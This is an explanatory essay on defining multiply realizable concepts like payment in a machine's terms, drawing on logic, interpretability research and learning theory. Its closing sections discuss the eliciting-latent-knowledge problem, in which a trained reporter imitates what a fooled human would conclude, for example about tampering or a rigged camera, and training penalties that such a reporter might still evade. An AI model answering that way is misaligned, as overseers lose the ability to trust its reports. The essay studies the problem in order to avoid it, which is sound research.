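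- *Explicit definition:* there is one finite formula φ, in lower-level terms only, such that the theory implies that something is a payment if and only if φ is true of it.

An explicit definition also gives an implicit one. Beth's theorem (1953) is the surprising converse that a first-order theory explicitly defines every term it implicitly defines. Humberstone (1998), in *Note on Supervenience and Definability*, points out that we can read the theorem as the claim that a kind of supervenience implies a kind of reducibility.

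The proof shows where the finite formula comes from:

1. Make a copy of the theory in which the new term "payment\*" replaces "payment" everywhere. Leave the lower-level terms as they are.
2. The lower-level facts settle what is a payment, and they settle what is a payment\* in the same way. The two theories together therefore imply that every payment is a payment\*.
3. That implication needs only finitely many sentences from the two theories. A result called Craig's interpolation lemma then supplies a finite formula φ that uses only the terms the theories share, which are the lower-level ones. The original theory implies that φ is true of every payment, and the copy implies that everything φ is true of is a payment\*.
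4. The copy differs from the original only in the asterisk, so the original also implies that everything φ is true of is a payment. Hence φ is true of all payments and of nothing else.

If a first-order theory of coins, ledgers and debts fixed which events are payments in all its models, then payment would have a finite definition in the machine's terms, however many realizers it has. This follows from Beth's theorem, but the definition might be useless in practice. Butterfield notes in *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011) that the theorem puts no limit on the definition's length. He thinks this makes the result easier to accept, because nobody can be sure that a concept has no definition if a definition may be a billion pages long.

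The theorem also requires the lower-level terms to cover everything that matters. Suppose that in some countries all metal things and nothing else are money, while in others all non-metal things and nothing else are money. Within any one country, whether a thing is metal determines whether it is money. But "metal" doesn't define "money", because we also need to know which country we are in. Humberstone proved that when finitely many simple predicates like "metal" determine another predicate within each model in this way, there is always a finite set of candidate definitions, one of which is correct in any given model. With one predicate there are four candidates (the metal things, the non-metal things, everything and nothing). With k predicates there are at most 2^(2^k), which is 256 for three. To choose among the candidates, the machine needs facts about local law and custom, which belong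 to the total realizer of a payment.

### Where the theorem doesn't apply

Geoffrey Hellman and Frank Thompson saw in 1975 that Beth's theorem threatened their position. They believed that the physical facts fix all other facts, but that functional concepts have realizers too varied for a physical definition. As Butterfield explains, they answered that the theorem covers all the models of a first-order theory, and that some of those models don't represent real possibilities.

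Arithmetic is the clearest example. First-order theories of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on also have *non-standard models*, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. No set of first-order sentences about arithmetic can exclude these models. Hellman and Thompson thought it reasonable to consider only the models in which "number" has its usual meaning. But no first-order theory has exactly those models, so Beth's theorem doesn't apply to them.

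They later gave an example of a term that has no definition even though the lower-level facts fix what it applies to. We can give every sentence of arithmetic a code number and introduce a term that applies to the code numbers of the true sentences. The meanings of "zero", "plus" and "times" settle which sentences are true, but the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out their code numbers. This doesn't contradict Beth's theorem, because the axioms leave open whether the new term applies to some of the extra numbers in non-standard models.

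Chains of bank transfers are an example closer to payment. Suppose the machine's language can express only that one account sends money to another. It can then express that money went from Ana to Ben directly, or through one other account, or through two. But no first-order formula in this language is true exactly when a chain of some finite length links Ana to Ben. If one were, we could combine it with the sentences "there is no direct transfer", "there is no chain through one account", and so on for every length. Any finite number of these sentences could be true together with the formula, since the chain might be longer. In first-order logic it follows that all of them could be true together with the formula, so the formula would be true in a case where no chain links Ana to Ben.

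So Hellman and Thompson were right that a concept can depend entirely on the lower-level facts and still have no first-order definition. According to Dewar and colleagues, this can happen only if there is no theory whose models are exactly the possible combinations of lower-level and higher-level facts. There is no such theory for Ana's endless loan, for example. Any theory that allows her to default for the first time after ten instalments, or a hundred, or any other number, must also allow an impossible world in which she pays every instalment and "Ana never defaults" is false. Dewar and colleagues call the existence of such a theory a "reasonably strong" condition. For payment, the theory would have to allow every possible combination of payments with coins, ledgers and laws and exclude every impossible one, and nobody has a theory that does this.

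Dewar (2019), in *Supervenience, Reduction, and Translation*, looks instead for conditions on the map between levels that guarantee a finite translation. For languages like the one about instalments, he finds these conditions in topology, the mathematics of closeness and continuity. Two worlds are close if they agree on a long initial run of the basic sentences. The map is continuous if, for each higher-level sentence, finitely many basic sentences are enough in every world to determine whether it is true. When this holds, one finite group of basic sentences is enough for all worlds, so we can write the definition as a finite table. The endless loan violates the condition, because after any number of instalments Ana might still miss the next one. For first-order theories, Dewar derives similar conditions from ultraproducts, which combine infinitely many models into one.

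"Did Ana pay Ben on Monday?" is more like a question about the first ten instalments than one about all of them. A limited number of facts about the coins, the loan and the law would usually settle it, although a court might later have to decide whether the coins were stolen.

### A long list with a short rule

A real machine has finite memory, so it can distinguish only finitely many states. List's first premise then fails, and every set of the machine's states has a finite definition, even if it is just a list of the set's members. The remaining issue is the size of the definition.

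Take a row of switches and the concept "an odd number of these switches is on". With three switches, the concept covers four cases:

- only the first is on
- only the second is on
- only the third is on
- all three are on

With n switches, the list has 2^(n−1) disjuncts, because half of the 2^n possible settings have an odd number on. Grouping cases can't shorten the list, because each disjunct must specify the position of every switch. If it left one out, it would still hold after that switch was flipped, even though the number of switches on would then be even. Ten switches need 512 disjuncts, and 100 switches need about 6 × 10^29, which a computer reading a billion disjuncts a second would take about 20 trillion years to read.

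But the concept is very easy to compute. An XOR gate is a simple circuit whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The first two switches feed into one gate, that gate's output and the third switch feed into another, and so on to the end of the row. The last output is on exactly when an odd number of switches is on. If there are three switches and all are on, the first gate's output is off, so the second gate has one input off and one on, and its output is on.

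| Number of switches | Disjuncts in the list | Two-input XOR gates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 512 | 9 |
| 100 | about 6 × 10^29 | 99 |
| n | 2^(n−1) | n − 1 |

Adding a switch doubles the length of the list but requires only one more gate. A program can handle a row of any length with a single bit of memory, which it flips each time it comes to a switch that is on. If we don't know in advance how many switches there will be, the list is open-ended, yet the program is finite and never needs revising.

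The length of a list is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of the concept. A concept is hard for a machine if its members follow no short rule, and it can be easy even if it has too many members to list. Ten switches have 1,024 settings, and there are 2^1024 different sets of these settings. Fewer than 2^1000 descriptions are shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one set in 16 million has a description that short. Most sets of 512 settings have no such description. They have exactly as many members as the "odd" set, but specifying one takes nearly as many bits as marking each of the 1,024 settings as in or out. This is a finite form of List's counting argument.

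### When can a finite test exist?

To answer questions about payments, the machine needs a test that takes one event and its circumstances and returns "payment" or "not a payment". It never has to produce the whole disjunction. Likewise, people can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without a list of all grammatical sentences.

A concept can have such a test without having a first-order definition. The chain of transfers is an example. A program can mark Ana's account, then every account that received money from it, then every account that received money from those, until it marks Ben's or finds nothing new. With a thousand accounts, it will finish after at most 999 rounds.

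The reverse is also possible. Suppose that a contract releases Ana's money to Ben when a certain computer program stops running. "The money will be released" is easy to define, because it is true exactly if the program stops after some number of steps. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The machine could run the program and report the release if it happened, but while the program kept running, the machine might never be able to rule out a release. The endless loan has the opposite problem, since one missed instalment shows that Ana has defaulted but no number of payments shows that she never will. A deadline removes both difficulties. To find out whether the money was released by Monday, the machine only has to run the program until Monday.

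A finite test can exist when a limited number of facts settles each case, the machine's model contains those facts, and some procedure can always derive an answer from them in a finite number of steps. If the machine can be in only finitely many states, a test always exists in principle, because a table could list the answer for each state. In practice, the test must also fit in the machine's memory and finish soon enough to be useful.

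We have some reason to expect payment to have a test of manageable size. People apply the concept with brains of limited size, and they don't need a new definition to recognize a payment the first time they tap a phone on a card reader. But they start from what they already know about debts and money, whereas the machine has to start from coins, ink and ledgers. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the translation map c. From the human example, we can't infer how large c is, and we can infer little about events so unfamiliar that people couldn't judge them either.

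A test for payment would probably check the functional condition directly, whatever the material. For example, the machine could predict whether a shop would now accept the money from Ben and whether a court would now reject his claim against Ana. A new method of payment could pass this test, while the shoelace case would fail it. Developers would still have to establish that this is the right test and that training can produce it. The machine would also need to predict what shops and courts would do well enough to run the test, which is much harder than recognizing a coin.

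## What separates a correct disjunction from a rigged one?

Any test for payment picks out some set of machine states, but so does a random list. Suppose a bookkeeper has marked each of a thousand dealings between Ana and Ben "paid" or "not paid". Some entries are mistakes, such as a "paid" for the time Ben just held Ana's coins while she tied her shoe. The machine's model is detailed enough to represent each event as a different state. Somebody could therefore join all the states marked "paid" with "or" and claim that the result defines "payment" in the machine's terms. That definition would make every entry true, including the mistakes. It could be constructed in the same way even if the bookkeeper had tossed a coin for each entry.

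A *rigged disjunction* is a set of machine states drawn up to fit a record of answers. Someone can make one for any record that doesn't give two different answers for the same machine state, and states repeat less often in a finer model. The record also doesn't constrain the answer for the next event, since whoever draws up the set can include that event or leave it out.

Multiple realization makes a rigged disjunction hard to spot. If every real payment consisted of coins changing hands, a stray member would stand out. But coins, cheques and phone taps already look nothing alike, so we can't rule out the shoelace evening just because it doesn't resemble the other members. Fodor's rule that kinds appear in laws doesn't help either, because he thought that even the physical disjunction of the real payments appears in no law.

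A state belongs to the correct set, c⁻¹(Paid), because it meets the functional condition, regardless of what the bookkeeper wrote. She can therefore be wrong about it. But a list of states doesn't show why each one was included, so researchers have looked for restrictions that a rigged set would fail.

### Truth under some interpretation

In logic, a sentence is true or false only under an *interpretation*, which assigns a thing to each name and a set of things to each general term. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in an ordinary first-order language is true under some interpretation that uses only whole numbers. Consistency alone is therefore enough to make the bookkeeper's record true of whole numbers on some reading of "Ana", "Ben" and "paid".

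The same problem arises when developers train a second network, a reporter, to answer questions by reading the internal states of the first. Suppose the reporter were guaranteed always to translate, so that it gives each word some meaning among the first network's states and answers "yes" only if the sentence is true on that meaning. Training would still reward it only for agreeing with the answers that people have labelled. If they labelled the shoelace evening a payment, a rigged dictionary would score better than a correct one, and "diamond" might end up standing for the states that represent eggs. People who speak both French and English can correct a mistranslation from one to the other, but nothing in the first network can correct the reporter.

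Diamonds and eggs don't behave in exactly the same way, so more labelled answers will probably expose an accidental match between them eventually. But the reporter might instead learn a general rigging procedure that works out what the labeller would say and then builds an interpretation to fit. Further labels would never expose this procedure. Developers want truth under the *intended* interpretation, and logic doesn't determine which one that is.

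### Changing the states to see what happens

Philosophers met a similar difficulty when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. An early answer required only some mapping from the object's states to the states of the computation, in the right order. Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 objected that such mappings are far too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose a stricter standard called *causal abstraction*, on which the mapping must also hold when somebody intervenes on the states. The basic condition is:

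τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the low-level model and H is the high-level one. An intervention on L, such as holding one variable at a chosen value, is written i, and ω(i) is the matching intervention on H. The function τ translates low-level states into high-level ones, as c does. We compute the left side by applying i to L, running L and translating the result with τ. We compute the right side by translating i into ω(i) first and then running H with that intervention. The two results must agree for every intervention that ω covers.

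Suppose H has only two variables, "Ana has paid" and "Ben still has a claim", and the first determines the second. Setting "Ana has paid" to "yes" removes the claim. If we put the machine's model into the shoelace state, which the rigged set counts as a payment, it predicts that Ben will keep asking for his money. The two models disagree, so the set fails. The condition also detects omissions. If the set leaves out phone taps, a tap counts as "not paid" and Ben's claim should stand, but the machine's model predicts that he will drop it.

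This works only if "Ben still has a claim" already has a fixed meaning, because otherwise somebody could rig both terms together. In tests on neural networks, researchers usually fix the meanings of the inputs and outputs and search for the variables in between. Suppose a network sees two pairs of shapes and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One hypothesis is that it first works out whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. If the first pair is two circles and the second is a square and a star, it should answer "no". The researchers then replace the activations that supposedly record whether the first pair matches with those from a run where it didn't. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change to "yes", since now neither pair counts as matching. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps that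 turn out as the hypothesis predicts.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under intervention doesn't by itself locate the high-level variables in the low-level model. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable and one for the rest.

Demanding perfect agreement can also be a mistake, because a test that rewards only perfect fit would make the machine's errors part of the concept. Suppose the machine mistakes one skilfully forged cheque for a real one and predicts that Ben's claim is gone. The human concept of payment then fits the machine's model imperfectly, while "payment, or this forged cheque" fits it exactly. Geiger and colleagues discuss the same situation for a network that treats one unequal pair as equal. By their definition, the network strictly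 implements an algorithm with the exception built in. But they suggest that the simpler algorithm may explain more, and they note that on many accounts a state cannot represent something unless it could also misrepresent it.

### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Networks tend to spread information over many neurons, so researchers seldom find a variable in a neat group of them. In one network trained on the shapes task, no grouping of individual neurons matched the algorithm, but a grouping did after the researchers rotated the axes they used to describe the activations. A reversible redescription of this kind is called an *alignment map*. Rotations are simple, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be simple.

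Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
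- The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order, with neurons to spare.
- The network gives correct answers.

The second assumption makes the rigging possible. If every input produces distinct activations in a layer, a complicated enough map can identify the input from them, compute the algorithm's output, and choose new activations that lead to that output. The map then computes what the network was supposed to compute, much as the bookkeeper's list takes the place of the concept.

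The experiments also dropped the last assumption. On the shapes task, the most complex maps reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a small network with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences about two people. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the model should supply "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps fitted this algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size. They could also fit it to the two smallest models, which never learn the task.

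Two results suggest that some fits are better than others. First, an eight-layer map fitted the largest model almost perfectly even before training, although the model began to manage the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to that fit only once training was complete. Second, accuracy was low when the test used different names from those used to find the map. A rigged disjunction has the same weakness because it only records old cases. Someone could test for this by looking for a map using only coins and cheques, then trying it on payments made by tapping a phone.

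Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that even a tiny network can have many readings. They trained one to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, which made it small enough to search exhaustively. They tried only two algorithms, which break XOR into different intermediate steps. Both matched the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in 159 ways in total. They also searched for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and found 85, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in all.

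In further experiments, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. The number of readings fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, but adding gates beyond four didn't measurably reduce it further.

These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues allow that larger models trained on richer tasks may behave differently. They also consider the reply that an explanation only has to predict and control the network, so it hardly matters that thousands of explanations fit. That reply is reasonable if people ask only about outputs, but two readings that match on every output can still differ on whether an intermediate gate was on. "Did Ana pay Ben?" is often a question about an intermediate state, since the people who ask it may see only that Ben has stopped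 complaining. The results for several gates are a little encouraging here, because a machine that has to forecast shops, courts and tax returns has less freedom in where it represents payment than one that forecasts only Ben's mood.

### Are linear maps safe?

The theorem doesn't hold if only linear maps, such as rotations, count. But that restriction needs a reason, and Sutter and colleagues could find no principled way to trade a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Geiger and colleagues leave the permitted class of maps open, and think the choice should depend on what we want explanations for.

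Requiring linear maps may also exclude correct disjunctions. In the earlier example, only metal things are money in some countries, and only non-metal things are money in others. Suppose a layer of the network records just two yes-or-no facts, "metal" and "first kind of country". Something is money when both are true or both are false, and no weighted sum of the two facts with a single cut-off separates these cases from the others. A later layer could compute the combination, but a researcher who searched the earlier layer with linear maps would wrongly conclude that the information wasn't there.

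Some rigged variables also pass the test. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but has no outgoing connections and so affects nothing. A separate direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can define a new direction halfway between the two. If we copy the value along this new direction from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man, the difference in gender pushes the verb towards the plural. The model then appears to follow a rule that women take plural verbs, though it has never followed one. The paper's experiments found spurious variables of this kind in two tasks, grammatical agreement and the addition of two-digit numbers, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.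 A search for payment could similarly combine a record of the weekday that has no effect with whatever controls the forecast of Ben's claim, and wrongly identify its being Tuesday as a way for Ana to pay.

### Should nearby states get nearby answers?

Christiano suggested using the neighbours of a state. Suppose a camera shows a cat in a room, but somebody has hacked the camera and there is no cat. The correct map c sends this machine state to "the camera is hacked". A map that goes by what observers would believe sends it to "there is a cat". Now change the state slightly, so that the hack leaves a visible flicker. The correct map still gives "the camera is hacked", but the observers' map jumps from "there is a cat" to something quite different. Christiano hoped that a condition like continuity could exclude the second map. One form of it uses changes t that people can describe in words,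 such as "turn the camera a little to the left":

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Here f′ makes the change in the machine's state s′, and f makes it in the human state. As with causal abstraction, changing and then translating must give the same result as translating and then changing.

This would exclude most of the sets the coin-tossing bookkeeper might write down. Two evenings on which Ben briefly held the coins are nearly the same state, but her coin tosses would often put one in the set and leave the other out.

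But continuity does little to connect realizers that are far apart. Coins form one cluster of states, cheques another and phone taps a third, with no payments in between. A map can assign "paid" to every state in one cluster and "not paid" to every state in the next without any sudden jump between neighbours. With ten well-separated clusters there are 2^10 = 1,024 such maps, and continuity permits all of them. The condition is therefore weakest for concepts that have many counterparts.

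It can also reject correct sets. In the row of switches, flipping any one switch changes whether an odd number is on, so every neighbour of a member is a non-member, although the concept has a very short rule. Small changes can matter to payment too, since one wrong digit in an account number can send Ana's money to a stranger. Calling the wrong digit a *large* change because it matters to payment would be using the concept to define the distances. Christiano couldn't see how to make the idea work. Learning f′ without falling back on the observers' map is hard, and he thought it brittle to assume that changing a few bits of a machine state is always a small change.

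### A variable that different models would share

John Wentworth and David Lorell take another approach in *Natural Latents*. They ask when one model's hidden variable, or *latent*, must be a function of the latents in any other model that makes the same predictions. Let X1 and X2 be two observable parts of the world. A latent Λ is *natural* over them if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once we know Λ, learning X1 tells us nothing more about X2.
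- **Redundancy:** we can work out Λ from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

Temperature is an example. Two distant portions of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so we can measure it in either one. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one portion by examining those in the other.

The main theorem is that any latent that mediates between X1 and X2 determines any latent that is redundant over them. This is because a redundant latent is information that both parts carry, and everything they have in common has to pass through the mediator. So if Λ is natural, every rival model whose latents mediate must contain enough information to recover it. Conversely, a latent that is recoverable from every such rival must be recoverable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, because each trivially mediates and could therefore be a rival's latent.

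The result still holds approximately when there are small errors. If someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, the same side nearly always comes up more often in both. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about which side won the first (a fair coin toss has 1 bit). The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

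In the payment case, suppose that Ana's bank statement (X1) and Ben's (X2) are each enough to tell whether Ana paid, so that payment is redundant. If the machine's latents explain everything the two statements have in common, then those latents determine whether Ana paid, however many realizers payment has. This is good evidence that a correct map exists.

It is less useful for telling that map from a rigged one. Redundancy excludes a set that depends on something only one statement records, such as Ana's overdraft. But both statements show the date, so any list of dates also passes, even a random one. Requiring mediation as well excludes the random list, but it also excludes payment, because even after we know that Ana paid, her statement helps us predict the amount and the reference number on Ben's. The natural latent here is something like the whole shared record of the transaction, and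 "paid" is only one of many ways to group its values.

The theorem also assumes that both models assign the same probabilities to the observations, but people consult a machine partly because it predicts better than they do. Some pairs of observations also have no natural latent.

### What makes the difference?

Kim argued that if a physical state is enough to bring about an effect, the higher-level property that it realizes has no causal work left to do. List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, replied that being enough for an effect isn't the same as making the difference to it. On their account, F makes a difference to G if two conditions hold:

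1. In every relevantly similar situation with F, G is present.
2. In every relevantly similar situation without F, G is absent.

Suppose a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 mg, and patients recover only on 150 mg or more. A patient takes 150 mg and recovers. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because patients on 100 mg stay ill. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because patients on 200 mg recover too. The disjunction "150 or 200 mg" is what made the difference.

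The same conditions apply to payment, where G is the end of Ben's claim. "Coins passed from Ana to Ben" fails the first condition because of the shoelace evening, and the second because she could have paid by phone. The bookkeeper's set fails both. A set that contains every realizer of payment passes both, unless something else ends the claim. Of all the restrictions, this restriction suits multiple realization best, because it doesn't require the realizers to be near one another, lie along a line or have anything in common except their shared consequence.

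List and Menzies also discuss an experiment in which Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded individual neurons in monkeys and predicted from their firing rates, with 67.5% accuracy, which of eight targets a monkey would reach for. Many different sequences of firing give the same rate. If the exact sequence had been slightly different, the monkey would still have reached for the same target, so its intention made the difference rather than the exact sequence. In other cases, the more specific property makes the difference. A pigeon trained to peck at anything red responds to redness, but one trained to peck only at crimson responds to that particular shade.

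Kim would have objected that a cause has to *produce* its effect, and that the neurons are what produce it. This objection matters little when choosing between sets of machine states, because a set can include too many or too few states whichever level produces the effect.

A more serious problem is that any effect defines a set of states that lead to it. If the machine's model is deterministic, the set of all states that lead to the end of Ben's claim meets both conditions automatically. But that set also includes the evening when Ben forgives the loan over dinner, even though Ana hasn't paid him. To exclude that evening, we have to add another effect, such as Ana's being twenty euros poorer. The result also depends on which situations count as relevantly similar. If the only alternative we consider is that Ana stays at home, handing over the coins meets the second condition after all. Which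 effects belong to the role of payment and which alternatives are worth considering depend on the people who use the word, and developers have to convey both to the machine.

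## Can examples teach a machine which of its states fall under the concept?

Developers usually teach a machine a concept by labelling examples. They might collect events, label each one "payment" or "not a payment", and adjust the machine until its answers match the labels. But if everyone in the examples paid in coins or by card, the machine could match every label and still fail to classify the tap of a phone as a payment. This is a practical version of Kim's worry about jade, that finding jadeite to be green may be no evidence that nephrite is green.

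### How many ways of paying will the examples miss?

Suppose developers draw 1,000 payments independently from all the payments in a country. Coins and cards account for 80% of the country's payments. The other 20% is spread evenly over 200 rare realizers, such as one employer's meal vouchers, so each rare realizer accounts for one payment in 1,000.

The chance that a single example does not involve meal vouchers is 0.999, so the chance that none of the 1,000 examples do is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The same is true of each of the other rare realizers, so on average about 73 of the 200 never appear. Each accounts for 0.1% of payments, so together the missing ones make up about 7% of future cases.

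The labels don't determine whether any of those cases fall under the concept. If each of 73 unseen realizers could be either in or out, there are 2^73 rules (about 9 × 10^21) that classify the unseen realizers differently but all get a perfect score in training, so that score is no reason to prefer one rule over another.

Collecting more examples helps, but it helps less when the rare cases are spread over more realizers. With 3,000 examples, the unseen share would fall to about 1%. But if the same 20% were spread over 2,000 realizers, each used once in 10,000 payments, 1,000 examples would miss about 90% of the realizers, and the unseen share would be about 18%.

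### Estimating what nobody has seen

The developers wouldn't know how many rare realizers there are, but they could still estimate the unseen share. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way of doing this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* is:

unseen share ≈ (number of realizers seen exactly once) / (number of examples)

In the example with 200 rare realizers, the expected number seen exactly once is 200 × 1,000 × 0.001 × 0.999^999, or about 74. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 7%, which matches the true figure. With 2,000 rarer realizers, about 181 would be seen exactly once, and the estimate would be 18%, which also matches the true figure.

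*How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) recounts an observation that explains why this works. If one of the 1,000 examples is removed at random, its realizer is missing from the other 999 exactly when it was seen only once, so the chance of this is the number of such realizers divided by 1,000. The next payment is compared with the full 1,000 examples in almost the same way, so the same fraction estimates the chance that its realizer is new. The difference between 999 and 1,000 makes the estimate wrong by at most 0.2 percentage points on average.

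Any particular sample can be further off. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case average squared error is about 0.61 divided by the number of examples, which means a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points here. The estimate is much less reliable in small samples. In *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026) give an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers fell into six groups by meaning, three of which contained only one answer. That gives an estimate of 3/15, or 20%, close to the true value they assumed, 21%. But one more group with a single answer would have raised the estimate by almost seven points. They propose a correction that moves such fragile estimates towards 50%.

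### What the estimate assumes

The calculation assumes that future payments come from the same distribution as the examples. Nobody could tap a phone to pay in 1974, so no sample from that year, however large, could have hinted at phone payments. The assumption also fails if somebody looks for unusual cases. A fraudster would choose a method that was not in the examples, and so might an AI that searched through many plans for one that looked like a payment.

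The estimate also depends on how finely we sort the examples. If every payment counted as its own realizer, because no two are physically identical, all 1,000 would be seen exactly once and the estimate would be 100%. If we sorted them only into "physical" and "electronic", it would be 0%. The useful way to sort them is to group two payments together if learning about one would lead the machine to classify the other correctly. Developers may not know in advance which payments those are.

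The unseen share also differs from the error rate, because a machine may classify a realizer correctly without having seen it in training, and may misclassify one it has seen once or twice. Of the 200 rare realizers, only about 16 would appear three times or more. *Small Disjuncts*, a summary of research on this problem, describes 1989 experiments by Holte, Acker and Porter on learned concepts that consisted of several rules joined by "or". In one set of chess endgames, the rules that covered five training examples or fewer applied to only 12% of cases but produced 57% of the errors, so the error rate for those cases was about ten times as high as for the others.

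### When coins can teach about phones

Whether the missing 7% matters depends on what kind of fact a machine has to learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses Kalai and Vempala's distinction between arbitrary facts, which one can learn only by observing them, and systematic facts, which follow from rules. Birthdays are arbitrary, since knowing one person's doesn't help you work out another's. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that language models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it comes up so often. It also derives a lower limit on the error rate for arbitrary facts from the share of questions that appear only once in the training data. If it were arbitrary which events count as payments, the Good–Turing figure of 7% would be a reason to expect errors.

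But payments share a functional condition, and a machine that tested for it could classify forms of payment it had never seen. For example, it could check whether shops and courts would treat something as payment, and that one short rule covers coins, cards, vouchers and phone taps.

A standard calculation shows how much a short rule helps. Suppose the learner considers only a million short rules, and the developers label 1,000 events, including some that aren't payments. A rule that is wrong in more than 2% of cases has less than a 0.98^1000 chance, or about 1.7 in a billion, of matching all the labels. The chance that any such rule among the million matches them all is below 0.2%. So if the learner finds a rule that fits, that rule is almost certainly right in at least 98% of similar cases, including those with unseen realizers. This assurance depends on how many rules the learner considers,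 not on the number of realizers, and a learner that treated all 2^73 ways of completing the list as equally good wouldn't get it.

For this to work, the examples must include events that play part of the role of payment but not all of it. If Ben never forgives a loan in the examples, the learner could learn "Ben's claim ended" instead of "Ben was paid" and later count forgiveness as payment.

The assurance also covers only cases *similar* to the labelled ones. Two short rules can give the same answers in nearly every case people can label but different answers in cases they can't. Alignment researchers have worried about one such pair for years.

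### Answering as a person would

Suppose Ana tampers with Ben's banking app so that it shows twenty euros arriving, although no money has moved. The machine's model represents the tampering, since otherwise it couldn't predict what the app will show. The translation map c sends this state to one in which Ana hasn't paid, so the intended answer is "no". But a different rule would have the machine predict what the app will show, work out what a person would conclude from it, and answer "yes". Christiano wrote this rule as:

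HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

It uses the *human* model to infer from the observations ω what probably happened. It doesn't use the map c, and it uses the machine's own, more accurate model only to predict the observations when they aren't yet available.

When people can see what happened, both rules give the right answer, so if developers label only such cases, both rules will fit every label. If developers also label cases in which people are fooled, those labels will be wrong, and the human-imitating rule will fit them better than the other rule.

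Christiano also feared that the human-imitating rule might be simpler, in which case training that favours simple rules would tend to produce it. Both rules need the machine's model and the Answer function. The intended rule also needs c, while the human-imitating rule also needs the human model. Given the machine's model, c mostly determines a human model, so either addition specifies much the same thing. But the human model probably has a fairly short description of its own, because people seem to acquire it by something like a search for simple models that predict well in ordinary situations. There is no similar reason to expect c to have a short description. Christiano called this argument shaky and allowed that c might be simple.

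Multiple realization makes his worry more serious if c has to treat each realizer separately. Suppose that describing the human model takes a million bits and translating each realizer takes 1,000. With more than 1,000 realizers, c would be longer than the human model, and it would keep growing with each new way of paying while the human model stayed the same size. A short test of the functional condition would prevent this. So a shared feature that the machine can compute would both extend the examples to unseen realizers and keep the intended rule short enough to compete with the human model.

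### Can better data or a penalty favour translation?

In their 2021 report, Christiano and colleagues considered a reporter, a system that answers questions by reading the predicting network's states. They called a reporter that follows the rival rule a *human simulator* and looked for a training method that would avoid producing one even in the worst case.

One of their ideas was to have the person who does the tampering supply the labels. Ana could fake some transfers and mark them "not a payment" herself. A reporter that imitated ordinary onlookers would get these wrong. But a reporter could imitate an onlooker who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would classify all of Ana's fakes correctly and fail only on tricks that no person could have devised. AI assistants could teach people about more tricks, but Christiano and colleagues saw no guarantee that people would keep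 up, because training a network to predict might produce some knowledge more efficiently than any assistant could explain it.

They then considered penalties that might make training prefer translation even when both reporters give the same answers.

| What training penalizes | Why this might favour translation | How imitation could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A translator needs a definition of each concept, but an imitator needs the whole human model | Translation may get longer as the machine's model grows, while the human model stays the same size |
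| Computing time | A translator can reuse what the machine has already worked out | The training questions may need only easy human reasoning |
| Reliance on late results | The machine may work out that a theft happens before it works out what the camera will show | It may work out even earlier that people will be fooled |
| Inconsistent answers | An imitator reports tampering only when people could detect it, which may look odd across similar cases | An imitator could learn to make its answers look consistent |

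The objection to the third penalty is easiest to see with a thief who rigs the camera to always show the diamond in place, then waits for a good moment to steal it. Once he has rigged the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether he will take it is not yet settled. A reporter under pressure to answer early could therefore say "safe" straight away.

Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about penalizing computing time. They couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would make imitating human reasoning too slow to be worthwhile. They found no penalty that was sure to work, but they rejected any method that could conceivably fail, so this doesn't mean that imitation is likely in practice.

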